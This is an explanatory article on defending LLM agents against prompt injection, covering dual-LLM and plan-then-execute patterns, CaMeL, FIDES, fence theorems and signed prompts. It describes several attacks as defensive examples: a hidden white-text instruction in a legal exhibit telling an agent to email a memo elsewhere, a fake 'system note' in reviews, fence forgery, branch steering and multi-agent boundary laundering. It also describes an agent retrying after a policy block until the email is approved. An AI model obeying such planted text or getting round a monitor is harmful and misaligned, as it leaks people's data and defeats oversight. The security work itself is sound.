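# Designing auditable and resilient LLM integrations: cryptographic and procedural safeguards

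## What is an LLM integration, and how is it attacked?

An LLM integration is an application that feeds data to a large language model (LLM) and lets the model's output trigger actions, such as sending an email or changing a customer record. The model generates text by repeatedly producing a likely next piece from the words so far. If the model chooses a series of actions to complete a task, the integration is an agent. An error that would only produce bad text in an unconnected chatbot can send a client's papers to a stranger when the model is connected to a mailbox and a file store.

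People who build these systems want them to be resilient, so that hostile text or a broken component does limited damage, and auditable, so that someone who was not present can later establish what happened. They pursue both goals with cryptography, access control, record-keeping and office procedure.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a law firm's document agent that is allowed to read a single matter folder (the papers on one client's case), summarise it, and email documents. Zhao invented the firm's records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example shows how such a system fits together but is not evidence of how often one fails.

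### One request, step by step

Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to summarise the folder and send the summary to outside counsel. The request goes first to the harness, the code around the model. Some people also use "harness" for a whole product or for the software that runs a benchmark. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines it by four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that reach an outside environment; active management of what the model reads; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

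The harness first assembles a prompt, a process that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The prompt starts as a list of items, each with a role that indicates its priority. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The prompt also includes descriptions of the available tools. Software then converts the list into one sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model continues that sequence.

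The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a function with stated arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model runs nothing itself; other code carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. In the law firm, the first tool call might ask for the contents of the folder. The harness fetches them, appends them to the prompt and queries the model again. A few rounds later, the model emits a call to send an email, with a recipient and an attachment as arguments.

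Two details of this loop matter for security. First, ordinary code can inspect the tool call and refuse it before the email is sent. A component that does this is called a monitor. Second, the prompt keeps growing. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so a document that the agent read in round two is still in the prompt in round nine. The harness replaces the history with a shorter version only when the sequence nears the context window, the most tokens a model can handle in one call.

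Many agents also have a memory that persists between sessions, and nearly all have a log, which the harness usually writes. Zhao's firm has two more components that keep records. An authorisation server issues grants, which are permissions specifying who may do what and with which arguments, and a mail gateway handles every external email. For one email on 4 March, the server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved its recipient and attachment. The agent's log shows the send at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery a second later. An auditor can compare these three separately written records of the same event.

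### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a vulnerable website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so if the visitor types part of a command, the database executes it.

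Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command first, with a blank in it, and the visitor's text afterwards. By then the database has already parsed the command, so it treats whatever fills the blank as data. This works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to keep code and data apart. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that natural language has no such grammar, and that training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they occur. Ordinary documents, such as contracts, are also full of instructions. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not how to beat prompt injection reliably.

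The harness labels the lawyer's request as user text and the folder's contents as tool output, and developers train models to rank the first above the second. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether those labels survive inside the model. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text inside each of five role labels so that only the label differed. When they applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening, style affected the scores more than the labels did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text.

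That was one conversation on one open-weight model, but the same measure also correlated with the success of real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers detected the least confusion about roles to 70% where they detected the most. This correlation could have other causes, but a further experiment makes a causal link more believable. For one attack that relied on imitating the model's reasoning, the researchers reworded the text to keep the argument but remove that style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

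*ASIDE* (2025) measures the separation between instructions and data more directly, using a test set of 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data part. Narisetty and colleagues, summarising earlier work with this kind of test, report that current models maintain no usable separation and that neither prompting nor further training reliably creates it.

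Could a better model fix this? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that no model of the usual design can fix it perfectly. Part of the argument concerns guessing, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guesser still errs at a rate of

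error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical spreads of representations and 1 when the two never overlap. With TV at 0.9 the guesser is wrong 5% of the time. And 5% is an average over ordinary text, whereas an attacker gets to choose text from the overlap.

The impossibility theorem rules out only a security guarantee from inside the model. It doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply to systems in which a component outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead. The overlap is certain for single tokens, since "send" has the same representation in a contract as in a command. For the later, context-dependent states that determine tool calls, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and cite published attacks as support. Their security property is also very strict. Two versions of an input with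 the same meaning must yield exactly the same probabilities for every control decision, so even a harmless difference counts as a failure.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reaches much the same conclusion without the mathematics. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges.

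### Direct and indirect injection

The hostile text in a prompt injection can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in content the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool result (indirect injection). *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the related term "jailbreaking" for getting a model to break its safety policies, with or without an injection.

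A law firm is vulnerable here because its case folders contain documents written by the other side. Suppose the opposing party includes an exhibit with an instruction, in white type on a white page, for any software reading it to send the settlement memo to another address. The lawyer can't see the instruction, but the harness appends the exhibit to the prompt. The prompt now contains both the lawyer's request and the hidden instruction, and the next tool call could carry out either one.

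Greshake and colleagues also describe injections delivered through pages that a search engine will retrieve, messages to an assistant that reads mail, and text that a user copies and pastes without checking it. The harms they describe include data theft, fraud, injections that spread by email from one assistant to the next, loss of service, and false summaries. False summaries are hard to catch for any defence that monitors tool calls, because an injection in an exhibit can cause the agent to leave a damaging clause out of its summary without taking any forbidden action.

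The effect can outlast the document. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for the practice of designing each stage of a system to accept the previous stage's output unchecked. In Schwarz's tests, directives planted in a conversation could persist across turns and take effect later, on a harmless cue. The tests were text-only sessions with 2025 models and no tools attached, so they show that directives can persist, but not that they can cause damage. In the law firm, a directive could persist if the agent saved a tainted summary to memory and started next week's task from that summary, without the exhibit.

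Most of the literature assumes roughly the same attacker. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows the system's design and defences, and can keep trying and adjusting. The attacker cannot change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or the enforcement layer, which includes the monitor. Designs that use cryptography also assume the attacker does not hold the secret keys. The opposing party can therefore write anything in an exhibit, and may know which product the firm uses, but it cannot edit the monitor's rules or sign an approval as one of the firm's partners.

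This attacker model comes with a rule that gives each source a trust level, which determines how far its content may influence actions. The developer's system prompt and the lawyer's typed request rank high. Everything else ranks low, including the agent's own memory. A lawyer who pastes a paragraph from somewhere else into a request breaks the rule without noticing.

This picture leaves out insiders and suppliers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list both, including the operator with privileged access to logs and settings. Leaving them out is a fair simplification when considering resilience against a hostile exhibit, but a poor one for auditability, because the firm that leaked an email may have the best reason to alter the record of the leak.

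### Hashes, authentication codes, signatures and replay

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the settlement memo changes its hash. Zhao's mail gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. If that hash matches the one in the approval, the delivered file is the one somebody approved. But computing a plain hash requires no secret, so a person who can replace both the file and the stored hash can do so undetected. Hash chains, in which each log record contains the hash of the previous record, make that kind of edit harder to hide.

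The glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a MAC as a cryptographic checksum that uses a symmetric key, which is a secret that the sender and receiver share. The harness could attach a MAC to each request it sends to the gateway, which would recompute the code and reject any request that someone altered on the way. Since either of the two could have produced the code, a MAC cannot settle a dispute between them.

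A signer creates a digital signature with a private key that only they hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can present the signature to a third party as evidence. If the authorisation server signs each grant, an outside expert can check one a year later without trusting the harness. A signature doesn't show whether the content is safe. If the opposing party signed its exhibit, the signature would cover the white paragraph too.

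NIST's glossary describes a replay attack as capturing authentication or access control information and sending it again to produce an unauthorised effect. For example, if an attacker copied the genuine approval for the 4 March email and presented it again on 6 March, its signature would still be valid. Designers therefore include in such messages an expiry time or a number that the receiver accepts only once.

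### How resilience and auditability come apart

A resilient integration, based on David C's advice, is one designed to reduce both the likelihood of a successful attack and its impact, since injection may never have a complete cure. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, meaning that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of examining that evidence.

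The LLM integration at Zhao's firm was auditable but not resilient. On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after the user clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. Firm policy required a grant that a person had approved beforehand and that named the recipient and the attachment. The gateway logged the delivery with a hash that matches the agent's record, but the authorisation server's log contains no grant that covers it. Nothing stopped the email, but if the server's log is complete for the period, the records show that it broke the policy. They cannot show what the user meant by clicking "confirm".

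Now suppose that the firm had set the gateway to deliver only to outside counsel. The memo would not go to any other address, whatever instructions the white paragraph contained. Without dependable records, however, the firm could not tell in April who had approved which document for counsel. A second email in Zhao's case shows how this happens by accident. The agent's log entry doesn't identify a grant, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so it is unclear whether anyone approved the email.

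Nian and colleagues describe a less obvious version, in which the defence works but the log doesn't record it. A policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent retries with altered content, a human approves the second attempt, and the log shows only the email that was sent. An auditor reading that log cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or got around it after being blocked.

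## How can untrusted text be kept from choosing actions?

Once the law firm's agent has read the exhibit with the hidden instruction, that text can influence every later tool call. Designers can prevent this by fixing the actions before the model reads the exhibit, or by giving the exhibit to a second model that has no tools.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs of this kind. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so each design limits what the agent can do.

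### What an injection can still change under each pattern

The action selector is the most restrictive pattern. The model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. For example, a customer service chatbot might reply with a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. Hostile text in the order record can't affect the model, but the chatbot also can't answer questions about the record's contents.

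In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any tool results. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss named John Doe. The plan has two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails John Doe. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the email, so John Doe may receive a false schedule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this to control-flow integrity, an older software security idea that prevents attackers from pushing a program onto a path its developers didn't provide. The pattern doesn't protect against an injection in the user's own request, because the plan comes from that request.

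Map-reduce suits large sets of documents. A separate model instance reads each file and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no, and ordinary code or another model combines the answers. If the task is to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, text in a malicious file can cause the model to count that file as an invoice. But an attacker who can plant files could get the same result by planting an actual invoice.

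The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is the general form of map-reduce. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, the orchestrator, stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, and the privileged model handles only the variable's name. When the privileged model passes that name to an email tool, the orchestrator fills in the value. An injection can't create a new tool call, but it can control the variable's value. If the variable holds an email address that the quarantined model found in a letter, whoever wrote the letter can choose the email's recipient.

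Code-then-execute takes this further by having the model write a whole program, which can call tools and quarantined models. Ordinary software then runs the program. In the schedule example, the attacker can still change only the text that John Doe receives, as under plan-then-execute.

Context minimisation deals with a hostile user rather than a hostile document. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the harness then deletes the customer's message from the prompt before the model writes its reply. The injection may still have influenced the query.

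In most of these designs, the attacker can no longer add actions but still has some ability to alter values. Whether that matters depends on where the values end up, so the software has to track them.

### CaMeL: a program, a quarantined reader and an interpreter

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the dual LLM pattern with a record of each value's provenance. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes three parts: a planner, a quarantined model and an interpreter. If the lawyer asks for a summary of the folder to go to outside counsel, the planner might write this:

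```
docs = read_folder("client matter")
summary = quarantined_llm("Summarise these documents", docs)
send_email(to="outside counsel", body=summary)
```

The planner receives the lawyer's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the documents. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it.

1. On the first line, the interpreter fetches the documents and tags them with their source and with who may read them.
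2. On the second line, it hands them to the quarantined model, which has no tools. It tags the resulting summary as derived from all of the documents.
3. On the third line, before it sends anything, it runs the security policies. These are Python functions that examine the arguments of the call together with their tags. One policy might refuse to email text derived from private data to anybody who has no right to read that data.

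The white paragraph reaches only the quarantined model. If the injection works, `summary` contains something false, but the program still sends only one email, to the recipient the lawyer named.

The tags matter most when an argument comes from a document. If the lawyer had asked the agent to use the address in the latest letter, a dual LLM without tags would send the summary to whatever address the letter contained. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the letter, so a policy can block the call, provided someone has written one.

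AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks that plant injections in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median task, with GPT-4o as the model. Other teams have measured much lower completion rates for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), for example, used an adapted version of the released code and reported 29 of 97 tasks completed. The choice of policies probably explains some of the spread. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks with policy checks on, because the restrictions made many tasks impossible.

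Even without policies, CaMeL fails some tasks because the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of each tool's return format to get reasonable performance. Most of the remaining failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds an empty folder can look in another one, but a CaMeL program can do this only if the planner wrote code for that case.

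In a subtler attack, the attacker stays within a legitimate plan but uses false data to control which branch of the program runs. For example, the program might contain the instruction "if the letter is urgent, forward it to the duty partner, otherwise file it", and false data can decide which of the two happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the dual LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer's screen, introduces the term "branch steering" for this attack.

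The interpreter has weaknesses. Peters-Gill and colleagues, citing *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain that a variable can keep its trusted label even when its value depends on an untrusted condition. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a purpose-built language, because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to guarantee how information flows through a program.

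### When agents call other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found a case of this with three CaMeL agents. An orchestrator delegated work to a database agent and to a notification agent, which could send Slack messages and emails. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

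The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs correctly, because neither planner saw the planted text. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, and a CaMeL agent treats its caller's message as the user's request. The notification agent's planner therefore treated the injection as a trusted instruction and added an extra email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has the same vulnerability if one tool returns untrusted data, assuming that users may ask for any tool's result to be used in a later call.

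Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two channels, one for the instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and one for named variables, which the planner can refer to but not read. The interpreter blocks any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output and keeps the tags on variables as they pass between agents.

In a larger test, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two figures is about nine attacks in total, all against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. The job-applicant example and the proof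 are better evidence for the hole than these averages.

The effect on completed work was larger. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest. These runs had no data policies enabled, and adding some would probably lower the success rate further. The guarantee also covers only tree-shaped systems, in which each agent has one caller, and it assumes that the interpreter tracks dependencies correctly.

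### Labels, and why a mixed summary loses trust

CaMeL's planner has to plan every step in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a system that keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time, but constrains it with labels. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read it.

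When the agent derives something new from several pieces of data, the labels combine by fixed rules:

- integrity: trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- permitted readers: {A, B, C} + {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A result is trusted only if every input is trusted, and a person may read it only if they may read every input. Suppose the agent summarises a partner's private note and the opposing party's exhibit. The note is trusted, and only the firm and outside counsel may read it. The exhibit is untrusted, and both sides may read it. The exhibit makes the summary untrusted, and the note limits its readers to the firm and outside counsel.

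FIDES labels a model's output with the combined labels of everything in the prompt, so one untrusted exhibit makes the whole summary untrusted, even if the summary is mostly about the partner's note. It does this because the model mixes everything in its prompt when it writes, and the label-tracking code can't see which input shaped which sentence. The exhibit could have changed even the sentence that appears to report the note. Costa and colleagues concede that this rule may be more cautious than necessary. They mention that it could be relaxed by working out which messages influenced an answer and then regenerating the answer from those messages alone.

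The labels have an effect only when the monitor checks them. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the integrity policy, a consequential call may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Under the confidentiality policy, the agent may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. An injection can still hijack the agent under the confidentiality policy, but the agent can't then send the settlement memo to anyone who isn't on the memo's list.

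These rules quickly stop an ordinary agent from getting work done. Once a single untrusted email enters the prompt, every later call the model makes counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding any tool result that would worsen the conversation's label. The harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then make a trusted call with an untrusted argument, such as sending an email whose recipient comes from the user and whose body comes from a web page.

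Sometimes the model needs to know what is in the variable before it can choose the next step. For example, if the task is to set up a meeting when an email asks for one, the model needs to know whether the email does. FIDES can ask a quarantined model and restrict the answer to true or false. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but a true-or-false answer can't contain an instruction, so a policy may reasonably accept it.

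Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that reads everything. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent. With policy checks, none succeeded against any of the designs, after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand and excluded cases that it had misjudged or that the policies permitted. Without an attack, the designs completed the following percentages of tasks.

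| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovers much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policies rarely interfere and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, travel performance rose from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking failures will remain even with a better model, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

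The zero deserves some caution because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A law firm wouldn't know the attacks in advance and would have to guess which fields an opponent can write to.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. At that point, the framework treated unlabelled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation now gives untrusted and public as the default for unlabelled tool output. This is safer against injection, but if a developer forgets to label a tool that returns secrets, the framework would still let those secrets out. The documentation also warns that once untrusted content enters the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the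 developer removes that content.

### Relative security and the fence theorem

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into a call but not what an attacker can infer from which calls the agent makes. Noninterference, a stricter classical property, also covers these inferences because it requires that nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. But useful agents routinely violate noninterference. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times deliberately discloses information from the calendar.

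Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, asks instead what an injection adds to the disclosures that the task already involves. The method compares two agents that run the same fixed plan under the same monitor. The real agent contains a model that may obey instructions in untrusted text. The reference agent contains a model that never does. A leak consists of two runs with

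- the same input from the attacker,
- secrets s₁ in one run and s₂ in the other, and
- different messages reaching the attacker.

The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair (s₁, s₂) that it leaks, the reference agent leaks the same pair, possibly in response to different input. Take the assistant that sends its calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that contains only the instruction "send your calendar" makes the real agent disclose the calendar. The agent is still relatively secure under Dongol's definition, because the attacker could have learned the same thing with a genuine meeting request. If the email also extracts a password reset code, the agent is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent send that code.

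This definition allows an injection to reveal a whole secret at once if the agent already lets the attacker guess the secret and replies "right" or "wrong". The attacker can already tell any two possible secrets apart by guessing one of them, so the injection adds no new pair that the attacker can distinguish. Dongol defines a stricter, uniform version that rules this out.

A fence is a monitor rule that revokes certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. In the fence theorem, Dongol proves that any plan under that monitor is relatively secure if the fence revokes every tool an injection can call and no later input restores them. The uniform version also holds. In the proof, whenever the model obeys an injection, the monitor refuses the call and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent can wait during that step, and afterwards the two agents continue in the same way.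 Dongol checked the theory with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs.

The timing of the revocation turns out to be essential. In three of Dongol's examples, the plan itself contains a separate step that revokes sending:

| Example | Order of steps | What an injection can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | read the email, read a secret, revoke sending | the secret |
| Middle fence | read the email, revoke sending, read a secret | anything already in the agent's memory |
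| Early fence | revoke sending, then read the email | nothing |

The middle fence removes the agent's ability to send before it learns the secret, but the agent can still leak what it already remembers, such as last week's matter. This is because a model may obey an instruction as soon as it reads it, before the plan reaches the step that revokes its tools. A monitor that revokes the tools as part of the read leaves no such gap, so the theorem can place revocation at the first untrusted read. If revocation is a separate step, it has to come before that read.

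The theorem holds for a worst-case model, but only under certain conditions. Each injection must be a single call, and the model must follow injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so whether it follows one can't depend on a secret. The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and the proof compares only runs that receive the same number of messages between reads. If the agent runs in an endless loop, the model must also eventually stop following injections.

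The software must also send every tool call and every untrusted read through the monitor, hide refusals from the attacker, and display replies without loading images from the attacker's server. Dongol notes that the assumptions fail if memory carries over between sessions or if the agent uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control.

The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that makes the agent delete files without revealing anything. It also leaves out systems of several agents, mistaken plans, and tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. It doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare against. Most agents work this way, so a firm would have to adopt plan-then-execute before it could rely on the theorem.

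Dongol also applied relative security to small models of the dual LLM pattern. Without tags, the pattern leaks because the quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan then sends. With tags like CaMeL's, it is secure whatever the quarantined model does, provided the attacker can't see refused requests. But in that example, the monitor achieves this by refusing every reply, including the honest one. An injection can also still leak a private fact if the plan sends "1" in one branch and "0" in another, because it can steer the branch and neither constant carries a private tag. Dongol leaves for future work CaMeL's strict mode, which also tags values with the conditions they depend on.

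### The lawyer's summary, with and without sending

The law firm could rebuild its agent on the plan-then-execute pattern. When the lawyer asks it to send outside counsel a summary of the folder, the agent would fix a plan before opening the folder: read the documents, summarise them, and email the summary to the address listed for counsel in the firm's directory. The monitor would allow only that email.

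If the white paragraph in the exhibit then makes the model try to email the settlement memo elsewhere, the monitor blocks the call because it isn't in the plan. The paragraph can still affect the summary, for example by causing the agent to copy the memo into it. That would do little harm here, since outside counsel may read the memo. But if the plan had been to send the opposing party a summary of its own exhibits, the same copying would disclose the memo, and the firm would need confidentiality labels to prevent it.

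If the firm adds a fence that revokes email at the first untrusted read, the white paragraph can't cause any email to go out, to counsel's address or anywhere else. But the monitor also refuses the lawyer's planned email, because it comes after the exhibit, so the agent can only show the summary on screen. Changing the order doesn't help, because the agent can't send a summary of documents it hasn't read. Relative security doesn't measure this loss. It rates even a monitor that refuses everything as perfectly secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and faces the same refusals.

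The firm can still get the email sent in three ways. The lawyer can read the summary and send it by hand, which takes a minute or two and may be worth it for a settlement. The monitor could let one email through after a person has approved its exact text and recipient. Or the agent could start a fresh model session after writing the summary. Dongol's session fence restores the revoked tools at that point, because the new session's context doesn't contain the exhibit, and the plan can send the stored summary without showing it to the model again. This works only if the new session starts empty, because restoring the tools while the exhibit is still in the context would reopen the leak. A fresh session also doesn't correct a summary that the white paragraph has already falsified.

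## What does signing prompts and context prove?

CaMeL, FIDES and Dongol's fence all depend on accurate labels showing where each piece of text came from. If someone relabelled the opposing party's exhibit as part of the lawyer's request, the monitor would enforce its policy correctly but still allow an email it should have blocked. Labels can also get lost when a harness stores text and reads it back later. Several researchers have therefore proposed signing each piece of text together with its label, so that a later component can check both.

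A valid signature shows that a holder of the key vouched for exactly this text. It is less clear how much protection this provides, because the model can't check the signature itself, and the code that does so can't interpret the text.

### Shield, Signed-Prompt and FATH

One early design guards against a dishonest application rather than a hostile document. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies a shopping assistant whose developer can rewrite messages passing in either direction between the customer and the model. The paper's defence, Shield, has the customer sign each query together with a session number. A program at the model provider's end checks the signature, so the developer can add text but can't pass off an altered query as the customer's. The program then asks the model whether the added text distorts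 the query, and forwards only the signed query if the model reports an attack. Replies go through a similar check.

The signature check is exact, but the judgement about the added text can be wrong. In the main tests, Shield detected 99% to 100% of attacks with GPT-4, while its lowest rate with GPT-3.5 was 71%, for one kind of attack. In later designs too, cryptography can establish who supplied the text, but something else has to decide whether to act on it.

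*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) uses "signing" to mean a word substitution that involves no cryptography. An encoder replaces a sensitive word in the user's request with a nonsense word, such as "toeowx" for "delete", and the model issues a deletion command only in response to the nonsense word. An injected email that contains "delete" produces an error code instead. The nonsense word is a password, so anyone who learns it can put it in an email. In small tests, no attack obtained a deletion command from either of two models, although one model mishandled up to 27% of genuine user requests in some groups.

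*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) changes the secret with every query. It generates five tags using HMAC, a standard way of building a MAC from a hash function. Two tags mark the user's instruction and the outside text. The other three mark where the model should put its reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answer to any other instruction it finds. A parser then passes on only the answer in the user's tags. An attacker who can't see the tags can't write them into an email. But the model sees all of them, so an injection can still cause it to put its answer to the attacker's instruction in the user's tags.

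Attacks designed with knowledge of FATH never succeeded against GPT-3.5 but succeeded 26% to 34% of the time against a small Llama 3 model. Wang and colleagues also tested the defence with parts removed. Without the secret tags, these attacks succeeded 6% to 18% of the time. Removing the written security instructions weakened the defence more, and the attacks succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

### Prompt Fencing

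Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses real digital signatures. Software wraps each segment of the prompt in a "fence", a pair of markup tags. The opening tag states the type of content (instructions, content or data) and a trust rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted), and can add the source and the time. The signature covers the content and these details together:

σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M))

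Here C is the content, M is the metadata in a fixed order, ‖ joins the two, H is a hash function and SK is the private key. Changing a word of the content or the trust rating makes the signature σ invalid.

Before the prompt reaches the model, a gateway checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. Current models aren't trained on such fences, so Peh's software also adds instructions at the top of the prompt telling the model to follow only trusted segments and treat everything in an untrusted segment as data. At the law firm, the exhibit would be in a validly signed fence rated "untrusted", and the model would still read the white paragraph.

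Peh tested the design by having models rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Half the reviews contained a false end-of-review marker followed by a "system note" instructing the model to give a rating of 100. With plain prompts, the injection succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts (141 of 150 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 119 of 150 against Gemini 2.5 Pro). With fenced prompts, it succeeded in none of 300.

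This comparison doesn't isolate what the signatures contributed. The fenced prompts added tags, signatures and extra instructions to the plain ones all at once, and Peh didn't test unsigned tags or the instructions alone. None of the 300 attempts tried to forge a fence, so the gateway had nothing to reject. The fall from 260 to 0 therefore almost certainly comes from the tags and instructions, which work only if the model obeys them.

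Peh also tested a second type of attack, fence forgery, but only once. The planted text closed the untrusted fence early and opened a fake trusted one with an invented signature, and the gateway rejected the prompt. A single rejection is reasonable evidence here, because a sound signature scheme should reject every such forgery. But the code that assembles the prompt could stop this particular attack more simply by replacing any angle brackets in outside text with harmless codes, so that the text can't form a tag.

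Signatures become more useful when text sits in a database between labelling and use, because someone with write access could otherwise change a rating. Even then, Peh's signature doesn't tie a segment to one conversation or to a place in the prompt. The published checking procedure also doesn't check how old the timestamp is, so a genuine trusted segment from last month would pass again today.

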